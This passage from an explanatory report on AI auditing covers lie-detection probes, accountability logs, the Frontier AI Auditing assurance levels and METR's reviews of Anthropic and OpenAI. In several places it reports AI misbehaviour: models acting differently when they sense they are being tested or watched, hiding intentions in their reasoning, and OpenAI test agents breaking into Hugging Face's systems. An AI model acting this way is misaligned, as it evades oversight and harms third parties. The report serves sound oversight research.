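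The lie detector worked much less well on kinds of lies it had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so an auditor who reported only the 0.99 would give a very misleading impression. In one of the new settings, a model answered a user with harmful intentions differently than it did under neutral conditions, and the detector scored close to guessing, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. More training data often made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the detector had learned details specific to the old ones.

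Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can partly replace one another, so a company that refuses one might offer more of another. Their results support this for fairness but much less for lies, where data made up for missing access in only one of the four language models. For manipulated answers, no amount of data helped a probe that saw only the final output. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept thousands of queries instead of deep access when checking whether a hiring assistant favours men, but it would still need some access to confirm that the answers came from the real assistant.

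The experiment has several limits. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, far simpler than any commercial language model. The researchers also knew the right answers, which real auditors usually do not. Their charts of trade-offs between resources show the best of the 64 runs, which overstates how well the probe typically performs. But a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

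The experiment also leaves much of Casper and colleagues' case untested. The probe could not be used to retrain a model, inspect its training data or read the developer's documents. All three tasks involved detecting a problem without finding out who or what had caused it.

Language models may also be able to recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better during tests, good results reveal less about how it will behave with ordinary users. A larger sample reduces random error but does not solve this problem, because every answer in it may be untypical in the same way.

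### Records for a single event

Even a good audit of a model may not explain a particular accident, especially when several AI agents were giving one another instructions. Ordinary logs often cannot prove who wrote an entry or whether somebody has deleted one. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a record designed for disputes over blame, together with software that analyses it. It would work like this:

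1. Every agent, robot controller and human supervisor signs each message with a cryptographic key and lists the earlier messages that prompted it.
2. The system seals the messages at regular intervals, so that anyone can detect a later change.
3. After an accident, the software sets aside commands whose effects never reached the outcome.
4. It looks for the smallest sets of remaining messages, or missing ones, that made the difference, and grades each participant's causal responsibility.
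5. It reruns the events without the suspected cause to check that this would have made the harm less likely.

The grade is:

responsibility = 1/(*x* + *w*)

Here *x* is the smallest number of messages that would have had to differ to prevent the harm, and *w* is the number of other messages that the analysis must hold fixed to show this. Suppose two planning programs each order a warehouse robot to move, and it injures a worker. If either order alone would have moved the robot, both would have had to change to prevent the injury, so *x* is 2, *w* is 0 and each program gets a grade of ½. If the robot needed both orders to move, changing either one would have prevented the injury, so *x* is 1 and each program gets a grade of 1. The grades need not add up to 1, so an insurer could not use them directly to divide the cost.

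The software separately checks whether each participant broke a duty registered in advance. A supervisor who failed to order a required halt can therefore be at fault. A program that passed on a bad order while following all its rules counts as involved but not culpable.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language models that solved mathematics problems together, with faults added deliberately. Measured against the true grades, Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best alternative and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, while the language models used as judges always blamed someone. Forged entries made an innocent participant look guilty in every test with an unsigned log, but did not change Audita's verdict.

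All this evidence comes from simulations. Du and Chen also wrote the accident benchmark on which Audita scored perfectly, though they based it on 42 public records of robot accidents. On other researchers' logs, which nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 51% for the best language-model judge. The full method gives exact results only if a company can rerun its models exactly, which is often impossible with models it rents over the internet. It also cannot detect instructions that agents exchange outside the record.

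The verdict depends heavily on the registered duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of fault changed in about 70% of cases. Whoever writes the duties therefore strongly influences who gets blamed, and a company could write lenient ones for its own agents.

A signature also identifies only a key. After an OpenClaw agent published its attack on the matplotlib maintainer, a signed record could have shown which agent wrote the post and which instructions it was following, but the maintainer would still have needed someone to tell him who owned the key.

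## Auditing the whole company: the frontier proposals of 2026

An audit of one AI model cannot show whether its developer is running a riskier model in-house, or whether a thief could copy either one. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*, a plan for auditing the companies themselves. Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and left in 2024. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, quotes him as saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" because nobody forces them to work with outside experts.

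At the same time, Brundage launched a non-profit think tank to promote the plan, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). It had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the institute will build tools for auditors, try out a few audits with companies and work on standards. It does not intend to become an audit firm. Its staff had already helped write AEF-1, a short standard for outside evaluations, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". He wants a "gold standard" that would settle practical questions, such as when a developer must disclose how it trained a model and whether auditors should work on company-issued laptops.

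AVERI has no audit clients to please, but it has ties to people and organisations with a stake in auditing. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and wants audits to check compliance with standards it is writing. Employees of frontier developers have also given money, though no executives have, and five developers have offered free use of their models. No single donor provides most of the funding. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models or test products, and those organisations would gain work if audits became common.

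### What a frontier audit covers

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checks by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. An internal audit team does not qualify, even if it is separate from the product teams. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. A developer is at the frontier if its general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. The proposal is mainly for companies that keep their models' weights secret.

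This gives outsiders a larger role than developers had offered them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, described third-party assessments as a complement to the companies' own assessments, to be used "where appropriate".

Auditors would cover at least four kinds of risk:

- **Intentional misuse:** criminals or governments use a model for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or sexual abuse images.
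- **Unintended behaviour:** a system does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as permanently deleting critical files.
- **Information security:** someone steals a model's weights or customers' data, or sabotages a model.
- **Emergent social phenomena:** people become addicted to a chatbot or emotionally dependent on it, or it helps them to harm themselves.

Brundage and colleagues compared their list with seven companies' policies, the new frontier AI laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Information security was the only category that all of these fully included. The two state laws left out emergent social phenomena altogether.

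Auditors would judge a company against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. That is more demanding than the audit Illinois will require from 2028. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audit checks only whether a developer follows its own published framework. But Brundage and colleagues admit that there are no agreed detailed criteria for a frontier audit yet. They also find that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. So even an auditor with excellent access in 2026 could lack an agreed basis for saying that a company had done too little.

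### How a correct finding can mislead

The case for auditing companies instead of models is that an auditor can be right about a part and wrong about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes "abstraction errors" and describe four:

- **Choosing the wrong system.** An auditor finds that the company's main chatbot is well controlled. Meanwhile, selected partners are using a preview version with weaker safeguards, or employees have an internal tool with much broader permissions.
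- **Missing a change in configuration.** The model stays the same, but the company gives it access to a new tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users' questions to a different model. Test results from the old arrangement may no longer apply.
- **Testing safe parts of an unsafe whole.** A model refuses a harmful request in a single chat, but an agent built on it completes the same task in a series of harmless-looking steps. The opposite can also happen, when good controls make a dangerous model reasonably safe to use.
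- **Checking only the product's security.** The public service has strong protection, but the computers that store the weights do not, so thieves could bypass the product's safeguards entirely. At least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft.

To avoid these errors, the lead auditor would examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. The scheme for auditing language models at the layers of governance, model and application already covered decision-making, so hardware is the main addition. An unannounced training run still uses chips, so records of chip use can lead an auditor to a model the company has not mentioned.

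Judging a whole company is harder than judging a model, and nobody has a tested way of combining the evidence. An auditor might find strong safeguards against misuse, poor security and an anxious safety team. Brundage and colleagues suggest that researchers develop an organisational "safety case", a structured argument that the company is managing its risks, but they do not say how much weight to give each part.

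### Four levels of assurance

Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warned that people use words such as "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that the terms risk losing their meaning. Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by attaching one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to every audit:

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can rule out | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
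|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some attempts to break safeguards, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of logs and training data; safety documents, incident records and records of chip use | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive attacks on safeguards, interviews across departments, checks that the tested model is the one in use | Carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026 |
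| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Automatic monitoring of models and chips, study of models' internals, review of major decisions as managers make them | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Perhaps early 2027, with enough investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all infrastructure; full access to the organisation; inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, checks built into hardware, dismantling sample chips, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden uses of a model | Perhaps late 2027, with enough investment |

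They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading ones. AAL-1 is a modest start because auditors mostly take the company's word, and the result would not count as an audit in some other industries. AAL-4 draws on arms control and could one day help the United States and China check each other's promises.

The rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. A leading developer could easily afford any level. A start-up close to the frontier might struggle to pay for AAL-1, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might decide not to launch a product.

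The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be highly confident, at AAL-3, that a company's safeguards are poor. But because the levels are numbered from one to four, a company could easily advertise "AAL-2" as a safety grade. Auditors would therefore need to publish the conclusion next to the level, as Brundage and colleagues require in the public summary.

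Conclusions would also expire. Each one would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If these changed significantly, the company would lose the certification or face a review. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, do extra reviews after a major release or incident, and use software to watch for daily changes. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

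Much of the technology for the highest levels is still experimental. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that keeps both a company's model and an outside evaluator's test questions secret during an evaluation, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems from training to release, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

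### One claim at four levels

A developer may say that it tested a model for dangerous abilities before its staff began using it. Outsiders would find this claim hard to check, because employees can use a model for months before the public hears of it.

An AAL-1 auditor would receive a signed statement from the company and a summary of the test results. She could spend a few weeks testing the model herself and confirm that the results look plausible, but she could not confirm the order of events because the company would have supplied the dates.

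At AAL-2, the auditor could compare samples of the test logs with the record of when managers approved internal use, and ask engineers when they had actually started using the model. She could also repeat some of the tests and use a statistical "signature" of the model's answers to check that the company had tested the same version its staff were using. She would probably catch a company that had forgotten the tests or done them late, but she might miss a team that had quietly used an earlier version and left no trace in the records she sampled.

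An AAL-3 auditor would already have been monitoring the company when the model finished training, so she could watch the tests and the approval take place. She could also account for the company's computing power:

unexplained use = chip time available − chip time recorded

If the company has 100,000 chips, it has 3,000,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If its records account for 2,940,000 of these, 60,000 are unaccounted for. Training another model of the same kind might take 1,000,000 chip-days, so the company cannot have done that in secret. But a small team could have used the untested model on 100 chips all month, which takes only 3,000 chip-days. The records alone would not rule that out, so the auditor would have to rely on interviews, internal messages and her monitoring software.

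Even this calculation assumes that the company has declared all its chips and has not tampered with the records. AAL-4 is meant to test these assumptions. Several teams would inspect data centres without warning, the chips would produce signed records of what they had run, and employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computing. The remaining danger would be a method of cheating that nobody had thought of.

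By verifying this claim, the auditor would learn that the company had tested the model first, but not whether the tests were any good or whether the model had passed. A company could keep its promise by running one easy test, so auditors would also have to judge the tests.

A model's own behaviour can also complicate an audit. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine one. In August, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that models already behave differently depending on who they think is talking to them, though the average effect was small. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that models tended to answer more cautiously when they took someone for AI company staff. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning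 that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not, which makes the effect harder to detect. Giving auditors more access to the company would not by itself remove it.

### What the plan takes from earlier work

Brundage and colleagues cite surveys of algorithm auditors, frameworks for internal audits, earlier requirements for outside scrutiny of language models and the three-layer scheme as foundations for their plan. Some contributors to the earlier work are also co-authors of the plan, including Stephen Casper, who had argued that black-box access is not enough, and A. Feder Cooper, who had re-examined Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability.

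| | Earlier analyses and outside audits | Internal audits | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | Usually one system or product; later also the provider of a language model | One product before launch | The whole company, including its hardware |
| Who audits | Journalists, academics and contractors; reformers wanted independence and accreditation | Employees | Accredited outsiders, with limits on their financial ties to the company |
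| Access | Mostly from outside, though several researchers called for much more | Internal records and staff | Wider at each level, up to everything |
| Main concerns | Discrimination, wrong decisions and harm that nobody answers for | Conflicts with the company's own principles | Misuse, unintended behaviour, theft and harm to users' wellbeing |
| Use of models inside the company | Seldom considered | Not a focus | Included |
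| Timing | Often once, after release | During development | Repeated, with continuous monitoring at higher levels |
| Deception by the company | A known danger, with cryptographic proofs for some narrow cases | Auditors largely trust their colleagues | The two highest levels are designed to detect it |
| Companies that only use others' models | Often the main target, as in New York's hiring law | Covered if they audit themselves | Left out |
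| People who are harmed | Reformers wanted them involved in audits | Auditors forecast the effects on them | Their complaints can serve as evidence |

The plan extends nearly every part of the earlier work that concerns auditors and their evidence. It deals directly with the problem of many hands by having auditors find out who is responsible for what inside the company and report where this is unclear. Like financial auditors, they should also draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds information without a good reason.

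The company could also use the evidence to shift blame away from itself. Brundage and colleagues note that a good audit might help clear a developer in court and suggest that the fault lies elsewhere, "such as on the user of a product". Sometimes the fault will lie elsewhere. But an audit that covers the developer thoroughly and the user's situation hardly at all could make the user look like the only one at fault, much as certification of an autopilot made pilots look responsible for badly designed handovers.

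### Discrimination and complaints

The plan barely mentions discrimination, the subject of most audits before 2022. Biased output appears only in the glossary, as an example of unintended behaviour, a category limited to problems serious enough to risk large-scale harm. A model that thousands of employers use to rank applicants could qualify if it marked women down. However, none of the four levels includes a test for this, and an auditor who followed the list of methods would first check whether the model helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

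Brundage and colleagues checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. They found that the categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and had caused very significant harm. This is good evidence that they have not missed a whole class of disasters. It is much weaker evidence about discrimination, because one unfair rejection might not count as very significant harm, and the applicant may never learn that there was anything to report.

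Complaints also have a small role, since auditors may read bug reports, safety complaints and letters from campaign groups among many other kinds of evidence. People who complain have no right to a reply, while the audited company can correct factual errors in the draft, respond to the conclusions and ask for arbitration. The board and senior managers would receive the full report, as regulators sometimes would, and the public would get a summary.

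The authors concentrate on developers because developers control what a model can do, so one improvement there can make many products safer. They also argue that an audit of a company using someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has examined the model too. They leave out structural effects, such as economic upheaval or people losing skills by relying on AI, because these are hard to link to any one company's actions. They do not oppose audits of such effects, and they say that safety will also need checks on particular uses and industries.

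The reasoning about structural effects is sound, since an auditor could hardly tell one developer how much of a national decline in writing skills it caused. The argument about developers is convincing for stolen weights and weapons, but weaker for hiring. An auditor can measure how often a hiring tool selects men and women without knowing anything about the model inside it, and the result depends partly on a cut-off the employer chose. If auditors examine only the developer, nobody asks the employer about it.

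Other researchers are working on audits for the organisations left out. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried a general framework on a public agency's tool for allocating resources and interviewed six experts about it. They found early signs that the framework could identify problems specific to a system. The trial was small, but an agency deciding who gets help is much closer to the people affected than a model developer is.

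Critics have made a similar complaint about the audits that AI companies support. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes the views of Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now heads the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. In September she and her co-authors warned that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harm to civil rights and liberties. They also warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors.

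The January paper is broader than the industry's proposals because it includes emotional dependence and false medical advice. Bogen was not criticising it, but her point about civil rights applies to it as well. Adding a discrimination test to AAL-1 would take little extra work, since auditors at that level can already query the model as often as they need. Adding the employers would be harder because there are so many of them.

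### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues want private firms and non-profits, rather than governments, to do most of the auditing. They argue that most governments cannot hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, partly because AI companies pay so much more. They also worry that a government that both regulated AI companies and had its own staff inside them would have too much power, and could use an audit to punish a company it disliked. Governments would still set minimum requirements, license or supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones, because private auditors alone would not be enough. AAL-4 would probably need direct government involvement, for instance to handle national security secrets.

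The worry about political misuse is a good reason to separate auditors from regulators. The claim that governments lack the expertise is less certain. By the paper's own figures, the UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while two of the best-known private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have roughly 20 to 50 and 15 to 20 employees respectively. The American institute has far less money than the British one, so a government's expertise may depend on how much it is willing to spend.

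Aviation also shows the risk of relying on private experts. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the American regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the plane's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator felt "undue pressure" from managers. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors must be independent of the company, and that a regulator without its own experts may simply approve what it receives. Under their plan, the government would also need its own experts, so that it could recognise a bad audit by a private firm.

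That would be the job of a new "auditor of auditors". Like the board that *Outsider Oversight* proposed, it would follow the model of the American accounting board set up after Enron. The new body would be a non-profit, so it could pay more than a government agency. It would:

- write standards for audits, which governments would have to approve
- accredit auditors, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures
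- check the quality of an audit, for example by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access
- publish what it learns about the market for audits

Several governments would appoint and remove its board members, so that no one country controlled it, and many of the members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. This is a sensible defence against capture, although the United States and China may find it hard to agree on a board. The financial version has had mixed results. Its inspectors have repeatedly caught auditors ticking boxes and overlooking details, but the inspections have not ended these failings.

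The plan rules out payment by the audited company at AAL-3 but otherwise leaves open who should pay the auditors. It also leaves a risk that auditors grow too friendly with the staff. For continuous monitoring, Brundage and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed something similar in September, the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that it was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agreed that auditors who go for drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise them. But he also said that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents can be useless.

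Industry groups have a more basic objection to compulsory audits. NetChoice opposed one bill, arguing that it required audits for which nobody had defined a method or a way to certify auditors. This was a largely fair description of the field, and Brundage and colleagues say much the same, estimating that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. But the history of product testing suggests that laboratories appear once there is enough demand, so waiting for a mature profession before requiring any audits could mean waiting indefinitely. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy for health care and defence.

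Until laws create an overseer, customers, insurers and investors would have to press developers to accept audits. Some developers sell little to other businesses and may not feel that pressure. Another idea is to protect developers from certain lawsuits if they agree to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off, because the company would have less reason to be careful and the people it harmed would have less chance of compensation.

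The overseer could strike off an auditor who missed a serious fault, but it couldn't force the developer to fix the fault. Bogen's main criticism of outside testing is that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Brundage and colleagues agree, but leave most of those tools to governments and the market.

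## The first outside reviews of frontier developers, 2025 to 2026

While Brundage and colleagues were planning audits of whole companies, a few developers had begun letting outsiders examine parts of their safety work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, carried out much of this early work. It had very different terms from one review to the next:

| | Anthropic's report on sabotage, October 2025 | OpenAI security incident, August 2026 | Anthropic's report on misalignment, October 2026 | Speed of research at Anthropic, November 2026 |
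|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Anthropic asked for public comments | OpenAI asked for an inquiry | Anthropic engaged the reviewers | Anthropic offered access |
| Effort | About ten weeks | Three people, six days | "Relatively lightweight" | About two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks |
| Evidence | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, answers from staff | About 1,300 transcripts, conversations with staff | Anthropic's internal report only | Internal data, about 15 interviews |
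| Company's power over the text | Check before publication | Redact non-public information | Veto it or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What the company removed | Nothing | Nothing important, except where the investigators noted it | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Donations fund METR. AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also given it access to models and free tokens, the units they use to measure model usage.

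### Checking an argument about sabotage

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage. The report used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe, such as corrupting the data used to train its successors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses that argument. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted drafts, a separate review by one of Anthropic's own teams and some earlier test results. It also asked METR to comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified, and METR thought they were.

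METR, which had no power to search Anthropic's files, sent the company a checklist of assumptions on which METR's conclusion would depend. One was that nobody had trained the models to make their written reasoning look harmless. Developers read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model that is penalised for revealing them may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

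METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed, without first showing employees the answers. Anthropic let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by publication. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power behind its models had grown.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks. It was less convinced that the model's reasoning would reveal a bad goal, since a model might act on one without writing it down. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant problems with Anthropic's report. The final version listed nine minor and three significant problems, some of them new.

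Anthropic checked the review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing. METR understood informally that the check was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. METR thought its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. The review was probably close to the lowest of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed three months later, because METR had to take Anthropic's word for so much.

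### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

In its next risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed, but did not think Anthropic's evidence supported the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

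METR published this review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what METR had thought of the report before the company began to fix it. If METR had published only the updated review, the problems would have been much less visible.

The October 2026 review of Anthropic's next risk report was smaller. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers had not intended. They worked entirely from the internal version of Anthropic's report. The leading developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warns in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, not how they perform under stress.

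Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

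Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut any part of it. It deserves some credit for publishing such criticism with only minor changes, which METR made after hearing the company's comments. But reviewers who know about a veto may soften their criticism without being asked. If Anthropic had used the veto, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic mainly because its model was too weak to do much harm. That reason may also not last, because the model may soon have a stronger successor. How fast the company's models are improving therefore matters a great deal.

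### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had been working on that question since August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

During this work, Anthropic announced broader access for outsiders. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see this information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that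 six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

METR's main public measurement used an index that Anthropic calculates from its models' test scores. METR compared how fast the index had risen in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and by 19 points a year since, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

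Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders are unlikely to narrow that range, because they cannot see most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its overall conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

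These rights make the redactions much less misleading, since readers know that the published case is incomplete. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also plausible, because a public account of how it sped up its research could help others do the same. But no other reviewer can check whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that the company would not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Lilian Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question". The November assessment partly supports both Amodei and his critics, because Anthropic let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion but kept most of the best evidence for it secret.

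Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of the assessment. He supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Unlike METR's readers, Congress could question the company about the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors.

### Public and private versions

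METR saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could compare them. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

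The public statement may have been literally true. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic's estimate was below two could have confirmed it, but readers still wouldn't have known how close to two the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also reported that it was plausible Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy, although it agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

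Anthropic writes this policy itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects enough acceleration. After reading the policy and her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore did not concede that its July models had crossed the threshold.

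METR's work may have influenced the decision, but the timing is weak evidence that it did. Anthropic had all of METR's data and more, and a company preparing to go public has its own legal reasons to disclose important facts. The stated reason fits either explanation. METR had just published an estimate of Anthropic's overall rate of progress, but Anthropic could have made a similar estimate itself.

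### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned from six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, was working under contract to METR.

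Goyal and colleagues point out that the terms were restrictive. The investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. They could read the reasoning it had written during the incident, but they could not change one of its instructions to see whether it would behave differently, which would have been a good test of their explanation.

Wijk and colleagues covered events from 26 June to 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the activity leading up to the incident began in May, and that OpenAI did not discover its own agents were responsible until 20 July. The period covered therefore excluded most of the build-up and the last week of OpenAI's delay in realising what had happened.

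OpenAI published its own account of those periods on the same day. It admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It did not publish the instructions its researchers had given the agents or answer Forlini's question about them. The outside inquiry concentrated on the agents' behaviour, so the public had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of its own conduct. This is a serious accountability gap because only the company can be held responsible for the incident.

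The investigators still had good reasons to value the inquiry. OpenAI gave them transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, which they used to correct a common press account of why the agents acted as they did. Without the transcripts, outsiders could only have guessed at the agents' reasons. METR said the inquiry "sets an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". OpenAI said it was sharing lessons from its own investigation to help the industry contain and monitor AI models and respond to incidents.

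### Whether the reviewers were independent

METR's description of the inquiry as "independent" is harder to accept. Nothing suggests that OpenAI dictated any of the three investigators' conclusions, but it kept too much control over their work by the standard that Anderljung and colleagues set in 2023. OpenAI invited the investigators, agreed the questions with them, limited their access and could redact their report.

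*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues more broadly that METR is not independent of Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges adds that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and has committed to disclosing any conflicts it cannot remove.

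METR repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which counts against the suspicion that it simply protects its friends. A much stronger objection is that the reviewers lacked authority, since all these reviews depended on a company's permission and a company that disliked the result could refuse the next one. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight.

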